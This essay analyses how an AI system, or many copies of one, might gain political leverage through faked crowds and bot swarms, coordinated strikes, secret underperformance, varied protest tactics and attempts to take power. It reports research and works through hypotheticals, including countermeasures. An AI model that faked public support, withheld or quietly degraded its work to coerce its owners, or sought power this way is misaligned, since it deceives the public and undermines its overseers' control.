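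*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines such a system, called Emma, whose mind resembles an ordinary adult's. Emma cannot vote, and the company that owns her doesn't let her develop political opinions in case they annoy customers. The paper concludes that this treatment plausibly wrongs her, because she has an interest in the rules she lives under. It is hard to see why her origin in a data center should settle the matter. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) proposed that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. They also warned that arguments for human privilege can resemble old arguments for racial supremacy.

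Shulman and Bostrom noted that under ordinary democratic principles, digital minds that copy themselves quickly could become a huge majority and take political control. They suggested that if humans could duplicate themselves in the same way, constitutions would probably change so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". One possible rule would make the creator share a single vote with its copies, so an AI that made 300 million copies would have the same voting power as before.

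Bostrom and Shulman argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that once someone can mass-produce minds that will support any cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the making of minds. They accept that illegally mass-produced copies could have the same moral status as other minds, but would still allow limits on the copies' political power so that nobody gains by making them. The law already treats companies somewhat like this. A company can sue in its own name but can't vote, and *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that a corporate vote would give extra votes to whoever runs the company.

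The number of persons may also differ from the number of copies. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think a person exercises Rawls's two capacities over a whole life, and they doubt that an instance of a model that runs for a few minutes could be a person, even if it could feel. They also reject giving artificial persons the same rights as humans, partly because what makes an individual the same over time is so different for the two. An AI could therefore show that it has standing and still not gain more by copying itself.

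No electoral law governs a street protest, and its audience decides informally how much each participant counts. The audience for a protest by AI copies would be divided. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports a survey of experts on how the public would regard computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median forecast was that 60 percent of citizens would believe in such minds ten years after the first one existed. The median forecasts for support were 50 percent for basic protection from harm and 30 percent for civil rights beyond that. These are widely varying guesses by about 50 people about a distant situation. If they are roughly right, a substantial minority might take an AI's grievance seriously. A single Emma with a good case could probably persuade those people as well as a million copies could, and perhaps better, because she would seem less threatening.

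### Counterfeit crowds

An AI that lacks standing could try to gain it by posing as people who have it. Computer scientists call this the Sybil problem. If a system counts identities, and identities are easy to create, one participant can pretend to be many. Online polls, petitions and comment sections all have this weakness. A street demonstration mostly avoids it, because a person can't be in two places at once.

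The best-documented case in American politics didn't need advanced AI. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission invited public comments on whether to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, and received more than 22 million. The New York attorney general's office later found that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press. Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?* breaks down the total. A campaign for the broadband industry accounted for about 8.5 million, and a 19-year-old college student apparently submitted another 7.7 million, more than 25 times the size of the Leipzig crowd.

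Farrell and Schneier wrote *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming* just after the attorney general's report came out in 2021. They pointed out that investigators had caught the scheme because it was fairly crude, and warned that AI could write enormous numbers of comments that seemed genuine.

Companies now sell something close to this. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes LogiVote, a platform that writes a different comment for each user to post from their own account, and that has had clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. The paper also cites leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese firm whose system builds psychological profiles of its political targets and generates material to influence them. The documents show campaigns against Hong Kong's protest movement in 2020 and around Taiwan's 2024 election. As the Hong Kong case shows, regimes can fake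 public opinion too, and they may have more money for it than their challengers.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in Science in 2026) expects fully automated versions. It defines a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a common aim while varying their tone and content, and adjust to people's reactions with little human supervision. Older bots could be detected because they repeated the same text at the same time. A swarm could join different communities, argue with their members for months and make it seem that people who normally disagree had reached the same view.

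This distorts readers' estimate of the effective number of voices. Readers who see 10,000 accounts that differ in slang, interests and politics will assume that the correlation between them is low, and may give them the weight of 99 independent voices when they deserve the weight of one or two. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people adjust their opinions to those of their peers more than to evidence, which would make this mistake serious.

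Most of this is still a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as conditional. Earlier operations had unimpressive results. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake accounts on Twitter in 2016, one percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think that AI removes some of the limits on cost and speed that held back the human staff. But cheaper posts don't by themselves reach people who aren't listening. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which deals with Africa, argues that effective operations still depend on networks of people embedded in local life, so humans and AI will probably work together more often than AI will work alone.

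### How long a fake has to last

There were signs of fraud in the net neutrality comments in 2017, but the commission repealed the rules that year, and the attorney general's report did not appear until 2021. Fraud can therefore be exposed far too late to affect a decision, although none of this shows that the fake comments changed the commission's decision.

A fake protester could do more in a situation like Kuran's, where people are waiting to see what others do. In one version of the ten-person example, the boldest protests alone because the next two each want to see two others protesting first. If one convincing fake joins the boldest, the next two join as well. There are now three real protesters, which is enough for the person who needs three, and the rest follow. Even if someone unmasks the fake once those two have joined, nobody has a reason to go home, because each of the two can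 see two other real protesters.

A fake crowd would draw in real people only if they were already close to joining. If the ten were content, it would have only one eccentric alongside it until somebody noticed the deception. The trick is also harder in a street than on a screen, because anyone who comes to a square expecting 50,000 people can see whether they are there. An AI that took power this way and claimed to govern by popular consent would have to keep up the pretense for as long as it ruled.

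Being caught costs some operators very little. Three firms that generated the fake comments for the broadband campaign agreed to pay $4.4 million, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. That is about 52 cents for each of the 8.5 million comments. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud. Schroeder and colleagues add that some operators may welcome exposure, because it leaves people unsure whom to believe.

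A challenger that depends on its reputation has more to lose. If investigators found that an AI had invented half of an opposition movement's supporters, the regime could claim that the rest were fake too. It might claim this even without such a finding, since the possibility of swarms makes it easier to dismiss real critics as bots. Schroeder and colleagues also expect users and ranking algorithms to respond to floods of synthetic posts by relying on follower counts, verification badges and fame. Ordinary people would then find it harder to show their numbers online, so the AI would have weakened an advantage that it couldn't use itself.

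### Proof of personhood

One remedy is to require account holders to prove that each is a distinct human being. Proof-of-personhood schemes try to do this. They might use identity documents or a body scan, ideally with cryptography to keep the person's name separate from what they post. Even a small fee would help. Charging one dollar per comment would have added $8.5 million to the cost of the broadband campaign's fakes, nearly twice what the three firms eventually paid.

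Schroeder and colleagues favor stronger checks of this kind but don't expect them to solve the problem. Millions of people online have no identity documents, biometric scans endanger privacy, and criminals can hijack an account after its owner passes the check. Rules that require real names could expose dissidents and whistleblowers. Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting people post anonymously once verified, and rechecking accounts from time to time. In a dictatorship, the authorities that issue identity documents may be the ones people are protesting against, and they could deny documents to their opponents or use the checks to find them.

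Where such a scheme works, it removes most of the advantage of using copies to fake a crowd. An AI that wanted 10,000 verified voices would have to persuade, pay or trick 10,000 people into lending it their accounts. Language models have changed people's firmly held beliefs in laboratory experiments, so an AI could plausibly recruit people this way, but the size of its crowd would then depend on how many people it recruited rather than how many copies it ran.

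Those people also need not be independent of one another. Kunst and colleagues use the term "cyborg propaganda" for campaigns in which real, verified citizens post messages that an AI has written for them. They describe an app that prompts 5,000 supporters to respond to a tax bill and gives each one a caption in their own style. Every account would pass a test of personhood, but the audience doesn't know that one organizer is directing them all, so it overestimates how many people arrived at the opinion separately.

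Kunst and colleagues consider whether this turns citizens into mouthpieces or lets them pool their influence against richer opponents, as members of a trade union do. It may do both to some extent, since the users have agreed to post and their consent is as real as a signature on a petition. The researchers propose regulating the companies that run these apps as political action committees, the American organizations that raise and spend campaign money under disclosure rules. If readers then knew that 5,000 posts came from one instruction, they could count the argument once while still respecting the 5,000 people who chose to post it.

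## Who can stop an economy by refusing to work, people or AI systems?

A government that has lost its legitimacy can keep functioning as long as people do its work. Sharp argues that it is in much deeper trouble once they stop. A strike is the most familiar way of stopping, and unlike a march, it harms the government even if nobody is watching.

A strike causes losses until the strikers return or are replaced, and the strikers offer to return in exchange for a concession. The government has a reason to concede if it expects to lose more by holding out. The threat therefore depends on how much essential output stops and how long it would take to replace the people who produce it. A strike by a few thousand air traffic controllers, who take years to train, would worry a government more than a strike by a million people whose work is not essential. Strikers also lose wages and risk dismissal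 or prison, so the outcome depends partly on which side can hold out longer.

### Seventeen days in Gdańsk

In July 1980 Poland's communist government, deeply in debt to foreign lenders, raised prices while wages lagged, and strikes broke out in several cities. The Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk then fired Anna Walentynowicz, a popular crane operator and activist. On August 14 nearly 17,000 workers took control of the yard, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Poland's Solidarity strikes 1980*, and employees of 20 nearby factories joined them that day. The government cut the phone lines between the coast and the rest of the country, but news spread through underground papers and foreign radio. Within days the strikes had closed ports, and more than 200 factories had joined a common strike committee.

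Two days into the strike, the government offered to raise the shipyard workers' wages and rehire several people it had sacked. The strike leaders accepted, but several of the women on strike led a revolt against the deal, because officials had made similar promises to get strikers back to work in the 1970s and then broken them. The women wanted a free trade union, which could call another strike if the government broke its word again. The government agreed to a free union on August 31, 17 days after the strike began.

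The strikers worked for state-owned businesses, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, so the government bore the losses directly. A few days later it signed a separate agreement with coal miners in Silesia that ended weekend work, and its leaders later said this cut deeply into export earnings. When businesses are private, a stoppage first hurts their owners, who may then pressure the government. *The Pillars of Protest*, a report by Dahl, Gjerløw and Rudolfsen for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, describes how boycotts in South Africa cost businesses so much that the economic elite pushed for the negotiations that ended apartheid.

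The new Polish union, Solidarity, soon had between 9 and 10 million members, about a quarter of the population. On March 27, 1981, at least 12 million people stopped work for four hours as a warning. The government could not have replaced that many workers, but it declared martial law that December and spent several years trying to destroy the union. It did not negotiate with Solidarity again until 1989, when it also held partly free elections. A coalition led by Solidarity then took office.

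### Which workers make a difference?

Solidarity had a huge membership, a national organization and members in essential industries, so studying it alone can't separate the effects of the three. Statistical studies of many campaigns can separate them a little better. In *Striking it Free?*, Butcher, Gray and Mitchell (2017) collected new data on which civil resistance campaigns included national trade unions. They expected unions to give a campaign leverage, because the state partly depends on the networks of people that unions organize. They also expected unions to help a campaign survive setbacks, because unions combine strong local branches with a national structure.

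Campaigns with national unions were more likely to succeed in the short term, less likely to fail, and more likely to lead to democracy afterwards. The size of a campaign was robustly associated with short-term success, but not with avoiding failure or with later democracy. Size can be associated with success but not with avoiding failure because some campaigns neither win nor collapse within the period studied.

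In *Who Revolts?* (2019), Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig classified each major opposition movement in the world from 1900 to 2006 by the social group that dominated it, such as industrial workers, the urban middle classes, rural laborers, or an ethnic or religious group. They then compared how often democracy followed each type of movement, and how often it followed when there was no mass opposition. Democracy followed most often after movements dominated by industrial workers, and this result held up against many alternative explanations. The evidence for middle-class movements was mixed.

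*We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (2019), the same researchers' summary for general readers, contrasts Tunisia with Egypt after the 2011 uprisings. Organized labor was part of the broad coalition that helped Tunisia become a democracy. Egypt's movement drew mainly on urban professionals, and a coup ended the country's democratic experiment in 2013. Tunisia's democracy has since broken down too, after its president suspended parliament in 2021. Peasant movements rarely led to democracy. One likely reason is that many peasants live on what they grow. Dahl and colleagues point out that such farmers can be numerous but produce little that the regime needs.

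This evidence does not prove that strikes caused democratization. Industrial workers also have unions, foreign labor networks and political parties to organize them, and may want democracy more than other groups do. Movements dominated by industrial workers are also less violent. Dahl and colleagues report that 69 percent of them used mainly nonviolent methods, compared with 25 percent of those led by peasants. And unions may be strongest in countries that were already likely to become democratic. *Who Revolt?*, an earlier version of the study covering the years to 2012, tried to account for the fact that opposition movements do not arise at random, and the result for industrial workers remained particularly robust. But *Labor and Democratization* (Collier and Mahoney, 1995) observed that historians and political scientists had long disagreed about how much the working class mattered, and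 a statistical association alone can't settle that disagreement.

It is also unclear how much a strike needs a union. In *The Industrial Workers' Movement*, Piven and Cloward studied American factory workers in the 1930s and concluded that their power came from their ability to disrupt the economy, not from organization. They argued that most strikes in the mid-1930s spread despite the existing unions. This can be reconciled with the union study. Disruption may be enough to win a concession, as it was for the shipyard workers by the second day of their strike, while an organization makes it harder for the government to take the concession back.

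### Adding labor and withholding it

Strikers get their power from withholding labor that other people already depend on, whereas starting new copies of an AI adds labor. An unauthorized AI with a million copies is therefore in a weaker position than the subsistence farmers. If every copy stopped tomorrow, customers who had unknowingly bought the AI's work would only have to find another freelancer.

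A widely deployed AI does work that it could withhold, such as scheduling freight or processing insurance claims. Its copies could also coordinate more easily than human strikers. A union has to persuade each worker to give up wages and trust that the others will do the same, while copies with the same weights could all refuse for the same reason without conferring. This correlation makes copies poor evidence of public opinion, but it could make their strikes very disciplined. And because they have no rent to pay, they could in principle refuse for as long as anyone kept them running.

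Miners who strike take their skills with them, but when an AI refuses to work, its owner still has the computers and can load another model onto them. Because all the copies share the same weights, the owner can replace the whole workforce at once by changing those weights.

### The cost of a stoppage

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a country's essential output is worth $100 million a day, and that the loss from a strike shrinks evenly to zero as replacements arrive. The average loss over the replacement period is then half the loss at the start, so

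total loss = daily output × share that stops × days to replace ÷ 2

Human strikers who stop 30 percent of this output and take 60 days to replace cost the country $30 million on the first day and $900 million in all. A strike by an AI that does 60 percent of the work and takes two days to replace costs $60 million on the first day but only $60 million in all. Even if the AI did all of the essential work, the total would be just $100 million. To match the human strike while doing 60 percent of the work, the AI would have to take 30 days to replace.

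These figures are invented, and the formula treats every hour of lost output as equally important. That is reasonable for insurance claims, which can wait a few days, but not for a hospital's oxygen supply or a power grid, where the first hour may do more damage than the next week. An AI that controlled such systems could make a serious threat with a short stoppage, so the sensible precaution is to keep a manual way of running them.

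An AI could also secretly work badly instead of refusing to work, and its owners would have no reason to replace it until they noticed. If it did a tenth less than it appeared to, the loss would be $6 million a day, and after 150 days it would equal the $900 million lost in the human strike. But a hidden slowdown does not coerce anyone, because a government can't give in to a demand that nobody has made. Once the AI announced what it wanted, its owners would start looking for a replacement.

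This also makes it hard for an AI to do what Solidarity did in March 1981, when a four-hour warning strike showed the government how much it would lose in a longer one. The workers were just as hard to replace after the warning, but a warning from an AI gives its owners time to prepare a substitute, which weakens the real strike. The AI would also have trouble enforcing any deal it won. The women at the shipyard held out for a union so that they could strike again, but once an AI has shown that it may stop work, its owners have a strong reason to make sure they can do without it next time.

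### How quickly could people replace an AI?

If an AI model refuses to work, the easiest substitute is often an earlier version of the same model. That version was doing the job a few months ago, runs on the same computers, and works with the existing software. But it would be useless if it shared whatever led its successor to refuse. Two versions trained on similar data with similar methods may well behave alike, so the earlier version is also the substitute most likely to refuse.

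Rival suppliers are less likely to have that problem, and several sell models of similar quality. In October 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI scored 55, and models from OpenAI and Google scored 53. Willison tried the Kimi model with a command that works with any service using the same interface as OpenAI's. For a simple task, changing supplier means changing an address and a model name. A bank that had built its fraud checks around one model would also have to test the new one before trusting it with customers' money, which could take weeks.

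The rival also needs enough computers. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). If that happened after an ordinary product launch, no single company could take over 60 percent of a country's essential work in two days using only its own machines.

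Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, get around this shortage. They can run on any suitable hardware available, including the machines that the striking AI was using. They are usually somewhat less capable than the best closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached each open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had been released a month before, and it was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

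Other measures give longer delays. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average gap of four months since January 2026, and six to seven months for cyber capabilities alone. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis from May 2026, puts the gap at roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Private benchmarks may be the better guide, since developers can't tune their models to questions they haven't seen.

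Even the longest of these gaps is a poor guide to how long replacement would take. An open model that is three months behind is available today, and a country that switched to it would have AI roughly as good as what it was using in September. The gap affects how well the substitute does the work. If it did only nine-tenths of what the striking AI had done, the country in the example would keep losing $6 million a day, or $540 million over 90 days. This continuing loss could matter more than the stoppage itself. It would also give the striking AI some bargaining power for as long as it remained the best model, because the country could replace it but would prefer not to.

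The last resort is to give the work back to people. That gets harder the longer they have gone without doing it, because clerks retire, firms stop training new ones, and people forget how the old forms worked. If a government came to distrust every available AI after one refused to work, and people needed two years to relearn the jobs, the same 60 percent stoppage would cost almost $22 billion instead of $60 million. An AI's strike power therefore depends less on how much work it does than on whether all its possible replacements fail at the same time. That is most likely if rival models also refuse, if the striking AI controls the computers a substitute would run on, or if people are afraid to switch on any replacement AI.

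### AI as a strikebreaker

The labor that copies add is of little use for a strike by AI, but it could be very useful against a strike by people. In the example, 30 percent of output stopped for the 60 days it took to replace the strikers. If AI could take over their work in three days, the loss would fall from $900 million to $45 million. The government could then wait out the strikers, even though they would be just as numerous and angry. The AI wouldn't need to want power or know that there was a strike.

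Using AI to replace strikers would not work for every job. An AI can process a striking clerk's files, but replacing a striking welder takes a robot that can weld and someone to install it. Shipyards like the one in Gdańsk would therefore be among the harder places to break a strike, and offices, including most government offices, would be among the easier ones.

The same change could weaken people's influence even without a strike. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states serve human interests fairly well largely because they need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy, and about 60 percent of national output pays for labor. Employers pay people because they need their work, and firms make what people want because people have that money to spend.

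In their account, AI breaks this circle by competing with people across nearly all cognitive work. A calculator replaced arithmetic, but somebody still had to know what to calculate, and AI can increasingly do both. Firms that insist on human workers and close human oversight lose business to firms that don't. Employers must pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers but face few equivalent requirements for AI. Firms and workers also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which speeds up the change and leaves a country without people who could do the work if its AI stopped. As wages shrink, strikes and boycotts lose their force. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has little incentive to keep its citizens represented.

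Kulveit and colleagues don't assume that any AI plans this. They describe a mild outcome, relative disempowerment, in which people remain rich but lose influence over what the economy is for. In the severe outcome, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs in a society that looks wealthy by the usual measures.

### Do citizens need to be useful?

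People could live well without wages if they owned shares in the companies that profit from AI, or if the state paid them a basic income. Kulveit and colleagues accept this, which is why they think the mild outcome is possible, but they worry about who would protect the income. An underpaid worker can stop working, but someone living on a basic income has nothing to withhold, and a shareholder depends on courts to enforce their claim.

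People who can't strike might still have enough power through voting, as long as elections are honest and the government obeys the result. Pensioners can't strike, for example, yet elected governments take great care not to offend them. Voting doesn't give people this power in a dictatorship, where they have most needed strikes.

States that do not need their citizens' labor have a mixed record on democracy. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviewed explanations for the rise and survival of democracy and concluded that large-scale automation of labor, with the inequality it may bring, is among the greatest threats to it. One piece of evidence is that countries living mainly off natural resources, such as the Gulf states, have tended to stay authoritarian even as they became rich. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. If AI profits have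 the same effect as oil revenue, countries with strong democratic institutions may keep them, while people elsewhere may find such institutions harder to win.

In the same review, von Knebel also gives reasons for doubt. The most relevant theory is that elites shared power partly because industry needed educated workers, whose bargaining power grew. But the benefits of educating a workforce take decades to appear and are spread across the whole economy, so von Knebel points out that an individual factory owner had little reason to support it. Rulers also extended the vote when they needed mass armies, which automation may make unnecessary too. Other explanations for why democracies last do not depend on labor. Democracies may be better at innovation, though studies disagree about this, or at making decisions and noticing mistakes. If those advantages survive automation, a democracy could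 outcompete its rivals even after its citizens had lost the power to strike. Von Knebel doubts that all of them will survive, because AI may also help autocrats process information, which has been one of their weaknesses.

The economic argument also relies on AI replacing nearly all human work. Partial replacement could have the opposite effect, because the rest of the economy may come to depend heavily on the few tasks that still need people. Suppose that only 5 percent of the workforce in the example still had jobs, but that nothing could be produced without them. If they took 60 days to replace, their strike would cost $3 billion, more than three times as much as the original one. Those workers might include the electricians and technicians who keep the data centers running, and a strike by them would eventually stop the AI as well. Everyone else would depend on these workers' support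 to exert this kind of pressure.

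## Would many copies of one AI bring a variety of tactics?

A regime may be able to wait out a strike, but it will have more trouble if people also stop buying from its allies and empty their accounts at its banks. In *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns*, Chenoweth and Stephan argue that mass participation gives a movement's leaders a wider variety of tactics.

If a movement marches to the same square every Saturday, the police learn when to close it. In the April 2025 speech, Chenoweth said that successful movements avoid relying too much on any one tactic, and order their tactics so that pressure builds while their members' exposure to risk stays low. For example, people might stay at home for three days instead of marching again, which can shut down an economy and leaves the police with no crowd to disperse. Using several tactics at once also makes it harder for a regime to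 replace lost income, because it can't cover a fall in tax revenue with the profits of state companies if customers are boycotting those too. A movement with members in many towns can also try something different in each. A boycott that fails in one town does little harm, and members elsewhere can copy one that works.

In East Timor's independence movement, civilians added a range of tactics, most of which guerrillas in the mountains could not have used. From 1988 the Clandestine Front, which had begun by supporting the guerrillas, built a large, decentralized network of activists. They timed protests to coincide with diplomats' visits and held sit-ins inside foreign embassies. After the massacre in Dili, they also took the campaign into Indonesia itself.

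Varied tactics, like large crowds, may partly be a sign of good organization, so it is hard to say how much they add by themselves.

### What each tactic in the Philippines needed

Communist guerrillas had fought the Philippine government for years and spread to every region of the country without taking power. In 1985 the reformist opposition united behind Aquino, who made clear that she would not tolerate violent attacks on opponents. Around the 1986 election, her supporters used at least five tactics, each of which required something different of them.

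| Tactic | Work that copies of an AI could do | What people had to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Election monitoring | Write training material, compare tallies | Presence in the polling stations |
| General strike | Draft the call, track which workplaces have joined | Jobs that somebody would miss |
| Boycott of state media and crony businesses | Trace who owns which company | Their custom and attention |
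| Run on state-controlled banks | Identify the banks, suggest a date | Deposits |
| Crowds around the rebel barracks | Plan routes, arrange food and water | Their bodies |

Copies could do nearly everything in the middle column, probably faster than volunteers did it in 1986. But little of that work would have hurt Marcos by itself. For example, even a perfect list of his cronies' businesses would not have reduced the owners' income unless customers stayed away.

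An AI with money could supply a little of what the last column lists. For example, it could open bank accounts through human helpers and then withdraw the deposits. But the damage would depend on how much money it had, and ten thousand copies sharing one fortune could withdraw no more than one copy could.

People also brought local knowledge. Copies of one AI have only the information somebody has written down. That may include a lot about the banks but very little about which street the tanks would use or which priest the soldiers' families trusted, so people would have to supply those details.

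Copies would also have tactics that Aquino's supporters lacked, such as breaking into government computers or writing a different letter to every official in the country, so an AI would not always have fewer tactics than a movement. But most of these tactics depend on computer networks. A regime can obstruct many of them at once by shutting the networks down, while people with no connection can still stay home from work. Chenoweth described how Myanmar's military government cut off the internet to stop people from organizing on Facebook, then restored it when it wanted news of its brutality to spread.

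### AI as campaign staff

The middle column of the table is a description of campaign staff. Chenoweth began to take this use of AI seriously after joking that somebody should ask ChatGPT how AI could support democracy movements. A research assistant did, and the long answer started a real discussion. Chenoweth's own list of work that AI could assist is now fairly long:

- mapping who is connected to whom, which groups keep a ruler in power and where their support might weaken
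- writing outreach material and translating it
- analyzing public sentiment and researching opponents
- noticing anomalies that may point to a threat to the movement's security
- allocating people and money, and deciding in what order to use tactics
- drafting legal briefs and petitions, and putting people in touch with legal help
- organizing a rapid response when members or property are under threat
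- finding other groups that might join a campaign
- coaching activists on the weak points of a plan before they try it

In one of Chenoweth's examples, from Russia's 2018 municipal elections, a group trained an algorithm to recognize the movements people make when they put a ballot in a box. The group ran it on what may have been millions of hours of webcam footage from polling stations. The algorithm flagged unusual movements, and the group found hundreds of instances of people stuffing boxes with marked ballots. No team of volunteers could have watched that much video. But the method needed cameras in the polling stations, and it could not detect an official changing the totals afterwards.

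This kind of help can give people who are already willing to act more tactics to choose from. For instance, several apps now show shoppers which products a campaign is boycotting, so they can join the boycott with almost no outward sign. Chenoweth hopes AI will also save organizers time, which they could spend on deliberation and strategy.

But Chenoweth worries that an AI coach would learn largely from the past 125 years of civil resistance, and methods that worked 60 years ago may not work now. If many movements ask the same model for advice, they may all get the same outdated plan. The police could ask the model too, and prepare for whatever it suggests.

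### How alike do copies think?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how much language models repeat themselves. Each of 25 models answered 100 open-ended requests, taken from real conversations with chatbots, 50 times each. The paper compared the answers using embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. Two texts with the same embedding have a similarity of 1. In 79 percent of cases, one model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

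Using the original team's data, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same request typically score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic and a style. Between 20 and 32 percent of such pairs scored above 0.8. They argued that 0.8 should not be compared with the scores of randomly paired answers, which mostly respond to unrelated requests and score only 0.1 to 0.2, making 0.8 look extreme. Some repetition remained after this correction, since pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs expressing different ideas.

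Researchers also lack a good measure of how varied people's answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and about 80 percent of the 750 answers compared time to a river. People have used that metaphor since Heraclitus, so the models may be repeating a human habit. The team tried to collect human answers for comparison but gave up on them because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

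Of the 750 answers in their data, 132 offered several metaphors instead of one, and 26 of the 37 distinct comparisons appeared only in those lists. This suggests that asking a model for several answers at once may produce more variety. A challenger that asks fifty copies for one plan each may get the same plan many times, but it could ask one copy for a list of fifty plans and give each copy a different one.

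A list does not remove shared mistakes, because a copy can't correct an error that it doesn't recognize. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied such mistakes in two sets of multiple-choice answers and one set of ratings of how well resumes suited jobs. In the set with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Random choice would have produced 33 percent. In the set with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

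More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. This may be partly because a good model fails only on the trickiest questions, where one wrong answer is especially plausible. These were mostly separate models, and copies of a single model presumably share even more errors.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants independently, about 0.3 percent would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent received none, which is about the share that five or six independent firms would have left out. This result overstates how much the models' mistakes overlap, because some firms drew the same model and some applicants may have deserved to be rejected everywhere.

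### Twenty plans

The cost of sameness is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that a challenger has twenty plans, each with a 10 percent chance of working. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

or 88 percent. If all twenty are the same plan and succeed or fail together, the chance is still 10 percent. With four different plans, each used by five copies, it is about 34 percent.

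Plans can look different and still depend on the same mistaken assumption. Suppose all twenty depend on bank clerks sympathizing with the movement, and there is a 50 percent chance that they do. If the clerks sympathize, each plan has an independent 20 percent chance of working. If they don't, every plan fails. Each plan still has a 10 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now only 49 percent. The challenger can't raise that chance above 50 percent by adding more plans unless it questions the assumption about the clerks.

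A lack of variety does much less harm when the shared plan is good. If twenty copies all follow one plan with a 90 percent chance of success, nineteen alternative plans could add at most ten percentage points. The calculation also assumes that the challenger can survive a failure and try again. A human movement usually survives a disappointing boycott, but an AI caught in one attempt to take power may not get to try the other nineteen plans.

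### Making copies less alike

The simplest way to make copies more varied is to give them different roles. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps on seven sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and medicine. Groups of AI agents either voted on an answer or debated it. Sixteen identical agents got about 65 percent of the answers right. Groups whose agents had different roles, such as a mathematician and a careful logician, matched this with 8 agents when voting and 12 when debating. Groups that mixed three different models needed 4 agents. Groups with both different models and different roles needed 2, and the best of these groups got about 77 percent right.

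Giving a copy a new job description therefore helped a little, and using a different model helped much more. But an AI that brings in other models, rather than only copying itself, needs the cooperation of systems that other companies trained, and those systems may refuse or report it. Yang and colleagues tested only small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, so mixing the strongest models may help less.

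Roles can even backfire when agents are generating ideas. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of agents write more than 10,000 research proposals and estimated the effective number of distinct ideas in each set. Groups that played experts from different fields produced the least variety, scoring 4.65. Groups that played junior researchers with nobody in charge produced the most, scoring 8.08, although an AI judge rated their proposals slightly lower for quality. In a separate test, increasing the group size from three agents to seven raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from about 3.1 to about 3.3.

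Chen and colleagues blamed the way the agents interacted more than the underlying model. It helped to have each agent write down its ideas before seeing the others', a method researchers first developed for human committees. Splitting the agents into subgroups kept them criticizing each other for longer. An AI could likewise keep its copies apart while they plan, but each copy would then learn more slowly from what the others have found.

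Neither team gave its agents different information, though doing so may be the more promising remedy for a political campaign. Copies with reports from twenty towns would have different facts to plan from, like the copies that each read a different prison's records. If the clerks in one town told a copy that they supported the regime, that copy would have a reason to drop the mistaken assumption that all the plans shared. An AI with allies in those towns could get such reports easily, but an AI hiding on a rented server would have to rely on whatever was online.

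### Would copies stick together?

Copies that think alike give a challenger fewer ideas, but their similarity could also spare it a lot of arguing. Human movements have to bargain over leaders and demands, as the Philippine opposition did before it could unite behind Aquino. They also face free-riding. Everyone who wants a dictator gone will benefit if he falls, whether or not they marched, so each is tempted to stay home and let others take the risk. Copies that all wanted the same outcome wouldn't need to bargain over it. If they also didn't mind being deleted, they would have no reason to leave the dangerous work to others.

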